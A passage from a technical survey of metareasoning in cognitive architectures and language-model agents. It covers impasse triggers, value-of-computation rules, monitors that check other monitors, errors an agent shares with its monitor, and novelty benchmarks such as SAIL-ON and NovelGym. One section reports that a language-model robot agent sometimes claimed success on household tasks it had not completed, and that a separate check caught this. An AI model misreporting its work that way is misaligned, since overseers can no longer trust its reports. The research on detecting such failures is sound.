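Laird and colleagues favour reusing ordinary reasoning. They propose an extension to the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of the structures that a human-like mind needs, which draws on architectures such as Soar, ACT-R and Sigma. In their proposal, reasoning becomes metareasoning when the information in working memory is about the agent's own thinking. This requires no new module, but working memory must be able to hold three further kinds of information:

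- the current state of each module, such as whether a memory search failed
- past episodes, so that the agent can review what it did
- imagined situations, marked so that the agent doesn't confuse them with the real one

Soar already has a version of each. ACT-R has no built-in mechanism for imagined situations, so its programmers mark them by convention.

The best argument for this approach is that an agent can apply all its abilities to its own thinking. Laird and colleagues give the example of an agent playing Wordle, in which players guess a five-letter word. The agent retrieves "tripe", along with a signal that the word is uncommon. It searches its memory of past games and finds none in which "tripe" was the answer, but gets a signal that the word is very familiar. It concludes that such a rare word is probably familiar because it was an earlier answer, so it discards "tripe". A separate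 metacognitive module would need its own version of these abilities or a way to use the existing ones. MIDCA, for example, has two sets of phases and two libraries of explanation patterns.

The disadvantage is that the agent can reason only about what is in working memory, so it can't inspect all its long-term knowledge for faults. Laird and colleagues accept this in return for efficient processing and a better fit with neural models of memory, though that fit matters little to someone building a delivery robot.

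The best argument for a separate cycle is that it runs independently of the lower one. When the Soar robot keeps pushing at the door, the rules that cause the loop also prevent the impasse that could end it. MIDCA's upper cycle runs after every phase, whether or not the lower cycle has found a problem.

*The Double Metareasoning Cycle in the CARINA Metacognitive Architecture* (Caro, Madera-Doval and colleagues) adds that separate cycles are easier to understand and build because each has its own function. CARINA has two metareasoning cycles, one for reasoning and one for memory. In a test, a CARINA agent matched Spanish-speaking students' descriptions of local problems to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. It failed on the word "ratero" (thief), which it had not linked to any goal. The memory cycle recommended a deeper search, and the agent found a synonym linked to the goal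 for peace and justice.

Caro and colleagues conclude that two cycles perform better than one, but they used answers from only 15 students and didn't test a single-cycle version. A Soar agent with a rule for failed memory searches could presumably have looked up synonyms too.

Cox and colleagues built MIDCA's metacognition as a separate module, but they concede that the separation is "not necessarily required computationally". They suggest that metacognition may be an aspect of cognition itself and leave the question to further research.

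CLARION and LIDA show the same division. CLARION has a separate metacognitive subsystem, which adjusts settings such as learning rates and decides how far to rely on symbolic or subsymbolic processing. It works closely with the subsystem that represents the agent's drives. LIDA has no metacognitive module. Instead, some of its ordinary action sequences regulate its deliberation, for instance by interrupting a strategy that has gone on too long, which would help at the locked door. But as Kralik and colleagues explain, small processes in LIDA compete for attention, and LIDA broadcasts only the winner's information to the rest of the system. A warning about the door might therefore not be broadcast.

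Kralik and colleagues note that metacognition needs a processing space connected to the agent's ordinary one but separate from it. Soar's substates provide such a space, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the agent also needs separate mechanisms to operate in that space.

Neither Laird and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues compare the two arrangements on the same task. For now, the choice probably depends on which failures the designer expects. Reusing ordinary reasoning makes sense if most failures will come from missing knowledge that the agent can work out or ask for. A separate cycle is better suited to cases where faulty reasoning might keep the agent from noticing the fault.

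### When thinking is worth the time

Reasoning about reasoning often takes time away from acting. MIDCA's lower cycle, for example, waits while its upper cycle runs. If each phase took 100 milliseconds and each check took 20, the agent would spend a sixth of its time on checks even when nothing was wrong.

Soar and HYDRA avoid most of this overhead when nothing is wrong, but a HYDRA repair can be slow. In CartPole++, an episode lasts at most four seconds of simulated time, so HYDRA's 19-second general search took longer than four full-length episodes, while its 1.34-second focused search took about a third of one. HYDRA searches after an episode has ended, so the pole doesn't fall in the meantime, but a robot blocking a corridor may not have time to wait for a repair.

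Running the two levels at the same time can reduce the delay. Caro and colleagues describe Alfred, a dialogue program that runs the Metacognitive Loop alongside its ordinary processing so that neither blocks the other. However, this makes it hard to study how the processes interact.

Ideally, an agent would think only when the expected benefit outweighed the time and resources used. Russell and Wefald proposed a rule for this in 1991, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarises. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the utility lost by performing the computation, assuming that the agent chooses any further computations optimally. The agent repeatedly performs the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then acts.

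This value is generally too hard to calculate exactly. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a common approximation, which assumes that the agent will act immediately after one more computation. In notation close to that of *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), this is

VOC(c, b) = E[maxₐ U(a | b′)] − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(c)

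where c is the computation, b is what the agent believes now, b′ is what it will believe afterwards, and U is the expected utility of action a. E stands for the average over the possible results of the computation.

Suppose the delivery robot's first push has failed. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that the door is stuck and will open on the next push, and an 80 per cent chance that it is locked. Another push takes 1 minute and the ramp takes 10. The robot could also find out which is true by searching its record of earlier pushes.

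| Next move | Door stuck | Door locked | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push again, then take the ramp if that fails | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Take the ramp now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Search the record, then choose (search time excluded) | 1 | 10 | 8.2 |

Without the search, the robot's best choice is to push again, which takes 9 minutes on average. The search reduces this by 0.8 minutes, or 48 seconds. If the search takes 30 seconds, its value is 18 seconds and the robot should do it. If it takes a minute, its value is −12 seconds and the robot should push the door instead.

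The benefit of the search depends on whether its result could change what the robot does. If the robot were 99 per cent sure that the door was locked, it would take the ramp anyway, and the search would save only about 5 seconds on average. If it thought the chance of a lock was 5 per cent, the search would save 3 seconds. A good trigger should therefore depend on both how uncertain the agent is about its next action and how badly the last one went.

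The one-step approximation can stop the agent too soon. Suppose the 30-second search consists of 20 seconds to find the earlier pushes and 10 seconds to compare them. Finding them doesn't change the robot's decision by itself, so the approximation gives that step a value of −20 seconds and the robot never starts, even though the two steps together are worth 18 seconds.

Calculating the value more accurately also takes time. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, notes that optimal metareasoning is computationally harder than optimal reasoning, a result that Lin and colleagues proved for a general class of problems. If the robot spent 20 seconds working out that its search was worth 18 seconds, it would have done better to skip the calculation. Sezener argues that, for an agent that already reasons well, perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none,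 because it reaches the same answer with more computation.

A small amount of metareasoning can still help. Sezener cites work by Hay and colleagues on UCT, a planning method that simulates many possible futures before choosing an action. They improved its performance even though they calculated the value of information only when choosing the first action of each simulation and left the rest to ordinary UCT. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) observes that earlier metareasoning methods for planning all used simplifications to avoid the full problem.

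The triggers in Soar, MIDCA and HYDRA don't calculate a value of computation. Cox and colleagues contrast their symbolic approach with methods based on decision theory. Detecting an impasse, a missing explanation or a high inconsistency score takes much less work than calculating that value, but it doesn't show whether further thought will help. A value-of-computation rule could have stopped HYDRA's futile repairs under extreme gravity, if the agent had estimated that no repair would improve its reward.

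### Who monitors the monitor

The meta-level can also make mistakes. A third level could check the second, but it might need a fourth, and so on. Kralik and colleagues compare this to the homunculus fallacy of explaining thinking by a little person inside the head, who would need another person inside theirs. They suggest either limiting in advance what the highest level can do or spreading metacognition across many components. They also expect an agent to need only a few levels in practice, and suggest it could stop metacognitive processes that are no longer worthwhile.

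MIDCA has only two levels, so if its upper cycle adopts a wrong explanation and makes a bad change to "open door", no third cycle checks the change. The mistake may be noticed only if the lower cycle encounters another surprise. Soar's substates can nest, but a wrong rule can go undetected at any depth. HYDRA tests a repaired model against later episodes, just as it tested the original, but it doesn't check whether its thresholds are sensible.

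Catriona Kennedy's Distributed Metacognition Framework divides metacognition among several agents. According to Caro and colleagues, one agent's meta-level can examine the reasoning of another agent's object level or meta-level, so no agent has to be at the top of a hierarchy. The agents must then agree enough on what to change. Caro and colleagues note that, in models of human thinking, competing specialists like these can cause indecision.

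A final check can also be much simpler than the reasoning it checks. For example, a timer could call the caretaker if a parcel hadn't arrived within 20 minutes. It would catch the Soar robot pushing at the door and the MIDCA robot replanning without an explanation, but not the HYDRA robot that took the ramp every day because its model had the wrong delay for the spring closer.

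## Giving a language-model agent impasses and a monitor

A Soar agent reaches an impasse when its rules fail to select an operator. A language model rarely stops this way. It assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so it can always sample one, and the sample usually looks like a reasonable next step.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* compares production systems with language models. A rule in a production system indicates a possible way to change a string, and a language model defines a probability distribution over such changes, so control methods developed for production systems might also suit language models. But the analogy doesn't cover impasses, which occur when a set of rules fails to produce a choice, because sampling always produces one.

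Suppose a language model runs the delivery robot by calling tools such as `open_door` and `drive_to`. At the locked door, it might call `open_door` again, or write that the door is now open and carry on. If the designer wants an impasse here, the program around the model has to create it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* divides that program into memory modules, a defined set of actions on memory and the outside world, and a procedure for choosing among those actions. An impasse would belong in that procedure.

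### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Nearest Soar impasse | Example at the locked door | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid tool call | State no-change | The model calls `unlock_door`, which doesn't exist. | Valid calls that do the wrong thing |
| Sampled actions disagree | Tie | Three samples push again and two take the ramp. | Errors that all the samples share |
| The action changes nothing | Operator no-change | The door is shut before and after the push. | Actions with the wrong effect |
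| Low confidence | None | The model gives the push a 30 per cent chance of working. | Confident errors |
| A failed outside check | None | The model reports a delivery, but the parcel is still in the gripper. | Anything the check doesn't cover |

Invalid calls are the easiest failures to detect, and a good error message also shows what kind of failure occurred. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave a language model control of a simulated household robot. The robot's "grab" tool fails if the object doesn't exist, is out of reach, or the robot is already holding something. The robot should drive closer if the object is out of reach, but put something down if its gripper is full. The "place" tool's error message names the condition that the agent violated. However, nothing in the program forces the agent to respond to error messages, so any replanning comes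 from the model's own reasoning.

The program can detect something like a tie by asking the model for its next action several times and comparing the tool names and arguments. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) describes a related method in which researchers trained many neural networks for the same task, then learned which disagreements indicated an error in the main one. The second stage matters because some disagreements are harmless. If the samples split between taking the ramp and calling the caretaker, both may be good choices, and a Soar programmer would mark them as indifferent. KnowNo, a robot planner, narrows its options to a calibrated set of plausible actions and asks a person for help if more than one remains.

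An action that changes nothing can trap an agent in a loop. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) contrasts an agent that repeats a failed call with one that identifies the type of error and switches strategy. It proposes inserting different kinds of error into tool outputs to see whether the agent's response changes, but leaves the experiments to future work. For the robot, the program only has to compare the door's state before and after each push. Many of a software agent's useful actions, such as reading a file, change nothing, so the trigger should apply only to actions that are expected to change something. The trigger also needs a time limit, like the Soar robot's, to allow for a slow door.

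*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that a confidence trigger depends on. *Calibration* is how well stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. *Sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that always reports 80 per cent confidence and is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could pick out its errors. A model that reports 99 per cent when it is right and 90 per cent when it is wrong is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 95 per cent would catch every error. A designer needs sensitivity for the trigger to work, and also needs calibration to judge whether acting on it is worthwhile.

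The evidence on both properties is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite some studies that found reflective behaviour resembling metacognition and others that found language models far from able to judge their own confidence well. Upreti and colleagues describe MIRROR, a test of 16 models from eight laboratories, which showed that models can have information about their own reliability but fail to use it when choosing actions. This is a good reason to put the threshold in the surrounding program, which can open an impasse regardless of what the model would have done next.

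Outside checks don't depend on the model's assessment of its own work. In Shaji and colleagues' system, the agent ends each task by reporting success or failure, and a separate test examines the simulated house. Agents sometimes reported success on tasks they had not completed. The published log comes from Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but the test works the same way for any model.

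Triggers don't have to be very accurate if the response to a false alarm does little harm. Shakarian reports a system that translates text into equations and sends suspected errors to a more powerful language model. Its error signals had a precision of 0.488, so more than half of the alarms were false, yet its final accuracy was 0.877. A false alarm only meant that the more powerful model redid a problem that had already been answered correctly. Even an accurate trigger may not improve results, because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't always reveal the right one.

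### How much of Soar and MIDCA modern agents already have

Fan and Lan compared the mechanisms of ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for running agents and 42 more specialised systems, to see how far those mechanisms have reached modern agents. They used work available by 26 July 2026 and scored each match on two scales.

| Code | Link to the older design |
|---|---|
| E1 | The newer work names the older architecture as the source of the mechanism. |
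| E2 | The newer system has a matching structure, with similar stored state and control. |
| E3 | It solves the same control problem with different internal workings. |
| E4 | Its organisation is similar, but there is no evidence of borrowing. |

| Code | Depth of implementation |
|---|---|
| D0 | A shared idea or label |
| D1 | An operation with a similar role that the program can call |
| D2 | Explicit stored state and components |
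| D3 | A trigger that runs the mechanism automatically |
| D4 | Experience that changes how the mechanism works later |

The scales are separate because a paper can cite Soar when its system copies very little of it, or leave Soar uncited when its system reproduces one of Soar's mechanisms. A high depth score applies only to the part that matches. A saved reflection scores D1 or D2 if its only possible use is to be included in a later prompt, and D4 only if feedback changes what the agent later chooses.

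For Soar, Fan and Lan found each main part somewhere, but in different systems:

| Systems | What they do | Code |
|---|---|---|
| PALADIN, AgentDebugX | Diagnose a failure and choose a recovery to match | E3/D3 |
| Shepherd | Lets a supervising agent rewind a run, branch from an earlier point and replay it | E2/D3 |
| AgentHER, Reflexion | Use failed attempts to change later behaviour | E3/D4 |

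None of the systems Fan and Lan reviewed connects these parts as Soar does. Soar opens an isolated subproblem for a particular type of impasse, returns a result of a defined kind, and stores that result with the conditions that made it valid. Fan and Lan argue that these connections matter. A recovery that isn't isolated can change the agent's situation before the diagnosis is confirmed, and an agent that stores a lesson without its conditions may later apply it where it doesn't hold.

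They give three reasons why the parts remain separate. Different components control memory, tools and recovery, so a failure detector may not have the information it needs to build a safe skill. Agents often store plans and lessons as ordinary text, whose meaning depends on how a later model call reads it. And benchmarks tend to reward improvements to a single component.

The language-model systems closest to MIDCA are ADAS and AFlow, which use test results to search for better agent programs and workflows, and MetaReflection, which turns past reflections into reusable instructions. All three reach E3/D4, but they make changes only between trials. Fan and Lan found no system that could respond to a diagnosis by replacing its planner, its rules for using tools or its stopping rule during a run. A filter that blocks a dangerous action wouldn't qualify, because it neither diagnoses the reasoning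 that led to the action nor selects another method.

All these codes are provisional because a single coder assigned them and no independent second coder has checked them, although Fan and Lan provide material for such a check. "Missing" means only missing from the systems they reviewed. They first identified six missing combinations, then dropped one after finding that GraSP already implemented it. They hypothesize that joining Soar's parts would improve a language-model agent, but their review doesn't show this.

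### From a locked door to a stored skill

For the delivery robot, the missing combination could work like this:

1. *Detect an impasse and label its type.* The program finds the door shut both before and after `open_door`, and labels the failure "no effect". It saves the goal, the attempted action and the observed state.
2. *Open a separate context.* The program pauses the main run and starts a new model call with this record instead of the full transcript. The new call can read the building's notes and look through the camera, but it can't move the robot. It has a limit of, say, ten tool calls.
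3. *Return only the decision.* The result has a fixed form: a list of actions and their expected effect. Here the actions are to message the caretaker, wait for a reply and call `open_door` again, and the expected effect is an open door. Everything else goes into a log.
4. *Check the decision.* The program confirms that the tools exist and that the robot may use them, carries out the actions and reads the door sensor. If the door is still shut, it opens another impasse and includes the failed remedy in the record. After a second failure, it calls a person.
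5. *Store the remedy as a skill.* If the door opens, the program saves the actions together with their conditions: this door, shut after a push, with the caretaker on duty. When the conditions next hold, the robot can use the skill without opening a separate context.

The separate context keeps failed ideas out of the main transcript. This may help on long tasks, since Upreti and colleagues cite evidence that agents perform worse with very long contexts. The new call cannot move the robot, which also deals with Fan and Lan's worry about untested recoveries but rules out experiments such as trying the handle with an empty gripper. The designer could let the call request one experiment at a time from the main program. If a colleague opens the door in the meantime, the program should discard the context, much as Soar discards a substate when the facts behind it change.

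Storing the right conditions is harder than storing the remedy. Soar's chunking can trace a result back to the facts that produced it, but a language model provides no such trace, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined its answer. The agent could instead repeat step 2 with one fact removed at a time and check whether the decision changes. A record with six facts would require at least six more model calls, and random variation between samples could hide the effect of removing a fact.

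*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that instead analyses whole runs after they end. The method sorts the agent's recorded thoughts into analysis, planning, validation and reflection, looks for the decisions that caused the outcome, and turns the findings into tips for later tasks. It could extract lessons from runs that never triggered an impasse. But a tip such as "check for a lock" depends on a later model call to apply it correctly, whereas the program could test a skill's conditions itself. If the robot has a written domain model, it could also use the lesson to correct the definition of "open door", as in the experiments where language models repaired PDDL.

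Existing systems cover some of the five steps:

| Step | What Fan and Lan found | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and label | PALADIN classifies tool errors, and AgentDebugX looks for root causes. | Using the label to open an isolated subproblem |
| Separate context | Shepherd can branch from a saved point in a run. | Opening a branch automatically for each type of impasse |
| Return only the decision | No reviewed system returns a result of a defined type from a recovery branch. | The whole step |
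| Check | AgentDebugX reruns the task after a repair, and GraSP checks each step of a skill. | Using the check to decide what to store |
| Store | AgentHER and Reflexion learn from failures, and SkVM revises compiled skills that keep failing. | Storing a recovery with the conditions that made it valid |

GraSP covers much of what happens after a skill is stored. It uses past success to estimate how far to trust a set of skills, checks conditions before and after each step, makes a limited number of repairs, and returns to general planning if the repairs fail. The step from a solved impasse to a skill that such a system could safely use remains untested.

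Fan and Lan recommend making the recovery state explicit before automating skill storage, because otherwise the agent may learn shortcuts whose conditions nobody can inspect. They would reject the whole combination if simple retries recovered as often, or if the stored rules caused harm.

### Language models as a source of knowledge for Soar

A designer can also leave Soar in control and use a language model to fill gaps in its knowledge. The agent then has impasses from the start and can consult the language model in a substate as one more source of knowledge. James Kirk, Robert Wray, Peter Lindes and John Laird took this approach in STARS, described in a 2024 paper on extracting task knowledge from language models. Their agent requests several possible answers, checks whether it can interpret and act on them in its current surroundings, asks the language model to repair unsuitable ones,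 and selects from the suitable ones.

In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the Soar rules themselves. They tested the system on 100 water-jug puzzles, such as measuring exactly one litre with a three-litre jug and a five-litre jug. One language model writes rules for proposing and carrying out moves, using a library of Soar documentation and examples. Soar runs the rules. A second model, the critic, reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the cycle repeats. The system adds the best rules so far to its library.

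| Method | Puzzles solved | Decisions needed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Basic hand-written rules | 84% | 3,390 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one example | 55% | 2,553 times |
| Qwen Max, given one example | 66% | 2,593 times |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 1.76 times |
| NL2GenSym with a Qwen model | 91% | 1.98 times |

Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Qwen Max produced working rules without an example. Removing the critic from NL2GenSym cut the success rate by 23 per cent and raised the number of decisions to more than 1,000 times the minimum. Feedback from running the rules seems to account for much of the improvement, since the smaller Gemini model did better with it than the larger one did without it.

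The gain in speed is less impressive because the hand-written rules were deliberately basic. They failed only on hard puzzles, where the search often exceeded the limit of 500,000 decisions. Soar's own look-ahead search or chunking would have been a tougher comparison. Yuan and colleagues' library includes examples of both, but they tested neither. Water-jug puzzles also have an exact test for success and are easy to repeat. A robot that learned rules for a real door this way would need a simulator that models the lock accurately.

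### When every option breaks a rule

An agent can know a lot and still find no acceptable action. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, study conflicts among the laws, orders, norms and goals that an agent should respect. Sometimes these constraints contradict each other. Other times they are compatible in principle, but the agent lacks the time or resources to satisfy them all, or doesn't know enough about the situation to tell whether it can.

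They propose that the agent recognise a conflict as new, identify its type, look for relevant information, choose a response, and monitor the result. The agent must recognise the conflict before it acts on its usual policy. This suggests a further trigger for a language-model agent, when it confidently chooses a valid action that would break a constraint.

Simulations of an autonomous ship illustrate what the agent needs to know. In one, pirates attack four merchant vessels at once and the ship can reach only one in time. Ranking its duties doesn't help, because all four attacks fall under the same duty. Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 versions of the scenario and compared three rules for choosing a vessel: the nearest, the one with the highest ransom, and the one with the largest expected saving, given the ransom and the chance of arriving in time. Choosing by expected saving avoided the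 most ransom on average. In a variation, command sends the ship a memo saying that more merchant vessels now carry water cannons. A ship that ignored the memo protected vessels that could have defended themselves and left others exposed.

The agent also has to judge its sources, since a memo from command deserves more weight than a post on social media. In another scenario, a sensible trade-off can violate a norm. A ship that weighed a rescue against returning to port sometimes spotted a sailor in the water and returned to port anyway. A policy of never abandoning a spotted sailor achieved nearly the same overall results.

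The simulations show that the extra knowledge matters, but they don't test whether an agent can discover it independently, because the researchers supplied the strategies and the relevant facts. The researchers also didn't survey people about what the ship should do. They hypothesize that a solution will need metacognition during operation, because an agent may have to reconsider how it frames a problem before it can solve it. A language model could suggest other ways to frame a conflict, but the agent would still have to decide which suggestions to trust.

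### Errors that the agent and its monitor share

If the same language model acts and monitors, it may approve its own mistakes. A model that treats every shut door as stuck could propose a second push as the agent and then approve it as the monitor. Giving the monitor a separate context helps if the error comes from the transcript, such as an earlier false statement that the caretaker had unlocked the door. A separate context doesn't remove an error that comes from the model's training.

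A monitor can miss errors that come from misconceptions it shares with the agent. Suppose it catches none of these errors but 80 per cent of the others. If half of the agent's errors come from shared misconceptions, the monitor will catch only 40 per cent overall. Testing it on artificial errors might not reveal this problem. Shakarian describes a critic that researchers trained on deliberately degraded reasoning from another language model. Such a critic may learn to recognise the damage but not the mistakes that seem plausible to both models.

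The surveys partly support both sides. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which prompting a model to reflect improved its reasoning, but also work showing that language models hallucinate with high certainty across many tasks and that reasoning models can reinforce their errors through flawed reflection. These findings are compatible, because reflection can correct a slip the model can recognise, such as a skipped step, while more reflection may only strengthen a false assumption.

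A different model from the agent's makes a better monitor if it makes different errors, though models with similar training may share some. Evidence that doesn't come from a language model is safer. Shakarian includes checks against human-written requirements, which can catch an error however plausible it seems to the agent. These checks can also fail, because people can write the wrong requirements or leave one out.

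NL2GenSym also uses a language model as its critic, but the critic receives a record of what happened when Soar ran the rules. Removing the critic also removes the generator's access to that record, so the experiment doesn't show how much the critic's own judgement contributed. Removing the critic but passing the record directly to the generator would separate the two effects.

Independent evidence matters most when the agent stores a remedy. Wrongly approving a second push wastes a minute, but an agent that stores "push again" as the remedy for a shut door may repeat the mistake on every delivery without opening the separate context that could correct it. The program should therefore use the door sensor to judge whether the remedy worked, and remove the stored remedy if the sensor later shows it failing.

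## Testing whether the meta-level earns its cost

A monitor can catch real faults and still make an agent worse if it interrupts too often, responds too late or uses time that the agent needed for its task. A designer can test whether the monitor helps by deliberately changing the agent's world and comparing how the agent performs with and without it.

A typical trial, like HYDRA's, is a series of episodes, such as 30 deliveries, with one lasting change at a point the agent doesn't know in advance. The tester repeats the trial many times, varying when the change occurs, because chance can decide the outcome of any single trial.

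### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False alarms | Share of trials in which the monitor reports a change before there is one |
| Missed changes | Share of trials in which the monitor never reports the change |
| Detection delay | Episodes from the change to the first correct alarm |
| Performance drop | Success rate before the change minus success rate just after it |
| Recovery time | Episodes, actions or computing time until performance is stable again |
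| Recovery level | Success rate once performance is stable |
| Computing cost | Extra computation, including when nothing has changed |

Detection delay can be misleading on its own because testers often average it only over the trials in which the agent detected the change. A monitor that detected only one change in ten, but always within one episode, would have a short average delay.

The delay also depends on the starting point. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) counts from the first step at which the agent could have observed the change. If the delivery robot doesn't use the door until its fifth delivery, the first four deliveries don't add to its monitor's delay.

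### SAIL-ON and NovelGym

From 2019 to 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA ran SAIL-ON, a programme to develop agents that could handle unexpected changes. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticised earlier tests in which researchers invented the novelties their own systems had to handle. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* by Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), SAIL-ON avoided this by having ten teams build agents and six other teams design the evaluations, with a firewall to keep the changes secret from the agents' designers. HYDRA's developers were one of the ten teams, but they chose the changes themselves in the experiments described earlier.

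SAIL-ON scored detection and response separately. A trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent reported the change after it happened and not before. For the response, the evaluators compared each agent with a baseline agent that had no means of handling novelty, using two ratios:

- *Novelty reaction performance* is the agent's performance after the change divided by the baseline's performance before it.
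- *Performance task improvement* is the agent's performance after the change divided by the sum of both agents' performance after it.

Suppose a baseline robot delivers 90 per cent of its parcels before the caretaker locks the door and 24 per cent afterwards, while a robot with a monitor delivers 72 per cent afterwards. The first ratio is 72/90 = 0.8, and the second is 72/(72 + 24) = 0.75. A second ratio of 0.5 would mean the monitor gave no advantage. The second ratio does not show how high the success rates are, because rates of 3 and 1 per cent would also give 0.75.

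Holder and colleagues report that how well agents performed after a change did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it. Some agents coped because their methods didn't rely on what had changed, just as a robot that always took the ramp would be unaffected by the lock.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a SAIL-ON agent that played Monopoly in trials of 100 games. For one group of changes to the game, the agent detected the change in only 32 per cent of trials but won 82 per cent of its games, compared with 76 per cent when nothing had changed. For another group, it detected the change in 48 per cent of trials, twice the best rival's rate, but won only 29 per cent of its games, while the best rival won 43 per cent.

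Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) provide a grid world, *NovelGym*, in which designers can run such tests. They compared RAPid-Learn, which learns a replacement for a failed step, with a neural network that continued its earlier training after the change. The table gives two of their results for the pogo-stick task.

| Change | Agent | Performance drop | Steps to adapt | Final success rate | Extra steps per task |
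|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fences around the trees | RAPid-Learn | 0.41 | 66,400 | 0.95 | 169 |
| Fences around the trees | Network | 1.00 | 701,760 | 0.92 | 91 |
| Crafting table on fire | RAPid-Learn | 1.00 | 252,000 | 0.95 | 143 |
| Crafting table on fire | Network | 1.00 | 127,200 | 0.96 | 103 |

(The last column is the time per task after adapting minus the time before. The published formula reverses the subtraction, but the results make sense only this way round.)

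Goel and colleagues write that RAPid-Learn adapted faster to every change, but their figures for the fire contradict this. RAPid-Learn also needed more steps per task after adapting to either change, so the choice between the two agents depends partly on how long the agent will work in the changed world.

Another of the changes added a helpful shortcut, a chest containing everything needed for the pogo stick. RAPid-Learn adapts only when an action fails, so it ignored the chest and kept succeeding as before. A test that counted only successes would not reveal the missed shortcut.

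### How false alarms add up

If a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each ordinary episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 episodes is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. In HYDRA, each false alarm could start an unnecessary repair.

False alarms also limit the share of trials that can count as correctly detected. That share can't exceed 70 per cent if the change comes after 7 episodes, or 21 per cent if it comes after 30, however good the monitor is at detecting real changes.

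Requiring four alarms in a row, as HYDRA does for two of its monitors in Science Birds, almost removes the problem. The chance that four given episodes all produce false alarms is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. A run of four can start at any of 27 points in 30 episodes, so the chance of any such run is below 0.02 per cent.

The delay is at least four episodes, and usually more, because the monitor may miss the change in some of them. If the monitor raises an alarm with probability p in each episode after the change, the average wait for k alarms in a row is (1 − pᵏ)/((1 − p)pᵏ) episodes.

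| Chance of an alarm in each episode after the change | Average wait for one alarm | Average wait for four in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 episodes | 5.2 episodes |
| 60% | 1.7 episodes | 16.8 episodes |
| 50% | 2 episodes | 30 episodes |

A less strict rule may work better for a weak monitor. If the agent responds to three alarms in any five episodes, the chance of a false response in 30 episodes is still below 2 per cent. When the chance of an alarm is 60 per cent per episode, this rule detects the change within five episodes in 68 per cent of trials, compared with 18 per cent for a rule that requires four alarms in a row.

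These calculations assume that errors are independent, but the causes of false alarms often persist. Low winter sun might confuse the delivery robot's camera for a whole week. Suppose the overall false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent, but each false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another in the next episode. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 episodes falls to 56 per cent because the alarms cluster, but the chance of four in a row rises from below 0.02 per cent to about 8.5 per cent. Requiring two monitors to agree is similarly weak protection if both use the same camera.

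Designers should therefore run whole trials in an unchanged world and count how many contain a false response, instead of multiplying the rate for single episodes. They need many trials, because even if 30 produce no false responses, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent per trial.

### Comparisons that isolate the meta-level

An agent with a meta-level may do better because it learns, because it replans or simply because it computes for longer. Four comparisons help to separate these explanations:

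- *No adaptation.* The agent carries on with its old model and methods. This shows how much harm the change does.
- *Replanning only.* This shows whether a new plan from the old model would have been enough.
- *The same learner without a monitor.* The agent learns or repairs its model after every episode, or at random times. This shows whether the trigger matters.
- *The same extra computing at the object level.* The agent plans for longer or considers more options. This shows whether the meta-level is a good use of the computing time.

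The main published tests of Soar, MIDCA and HYDRA include few of these.

| Comparison | Soar (chunking) | MIDCA (garden) | HYDRA (CartPole++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Yes, with learning off | Yes, but the agents differed in several ways | Yes |
| Replanning only | No | No | Yes, because the agent without repair still made new plans |
| Same learner without a monitor | No | No | No |
| Same extra computing at the object level | No | No | No |

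The Soar tests switched off learning but left impasses on, so they measure the value of keeping an answer but not of detecting that one is missing. A designer could test impasses by adding an agent that chooses at random whenever options tie. For MIDCA, the most useful addition would be the simpler agent that runs FOIL directly. For HYDRA, it would be an agent that searches for a repair after every episode.

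Testers can also tell the agent when the change happens, so that they can measure repair separately from detection. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of tests based on Science Birds, includes both agents that are told and agents that are not.

Monitoring can substantially slow language-model agents. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (2026) reports that having a language model criticise every step of a search agent's work increased total running time by 12 to 22 per cent. A design with less overhead ran a quick consistency check at every step and called a slower monitor only when the check found something abnormal. Nolte and colleagues describe a similar division in MIDCA, where statistical models check for anomalies and the more computationally demanding reasoning about the trace begins only if they find one.

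A fair test of the step-by-step critic would give the agent without it 12 to 22 per cent more time.

### Language-model agents in a changed terminal

In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (September 2026), Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how language-model agents that type commands into a computer terminal adapt. Each task has an instruction, a software environment and a program that grades the result. The researchers changed only the environment, without telling the agent, so that a method that used to work would fail.

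They built the tests with an automated process that used GPT-5.5 at every stage:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. The process keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 examines the attempts, lists what they take for granted, and proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions. A change can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it may do or how the environment responds.
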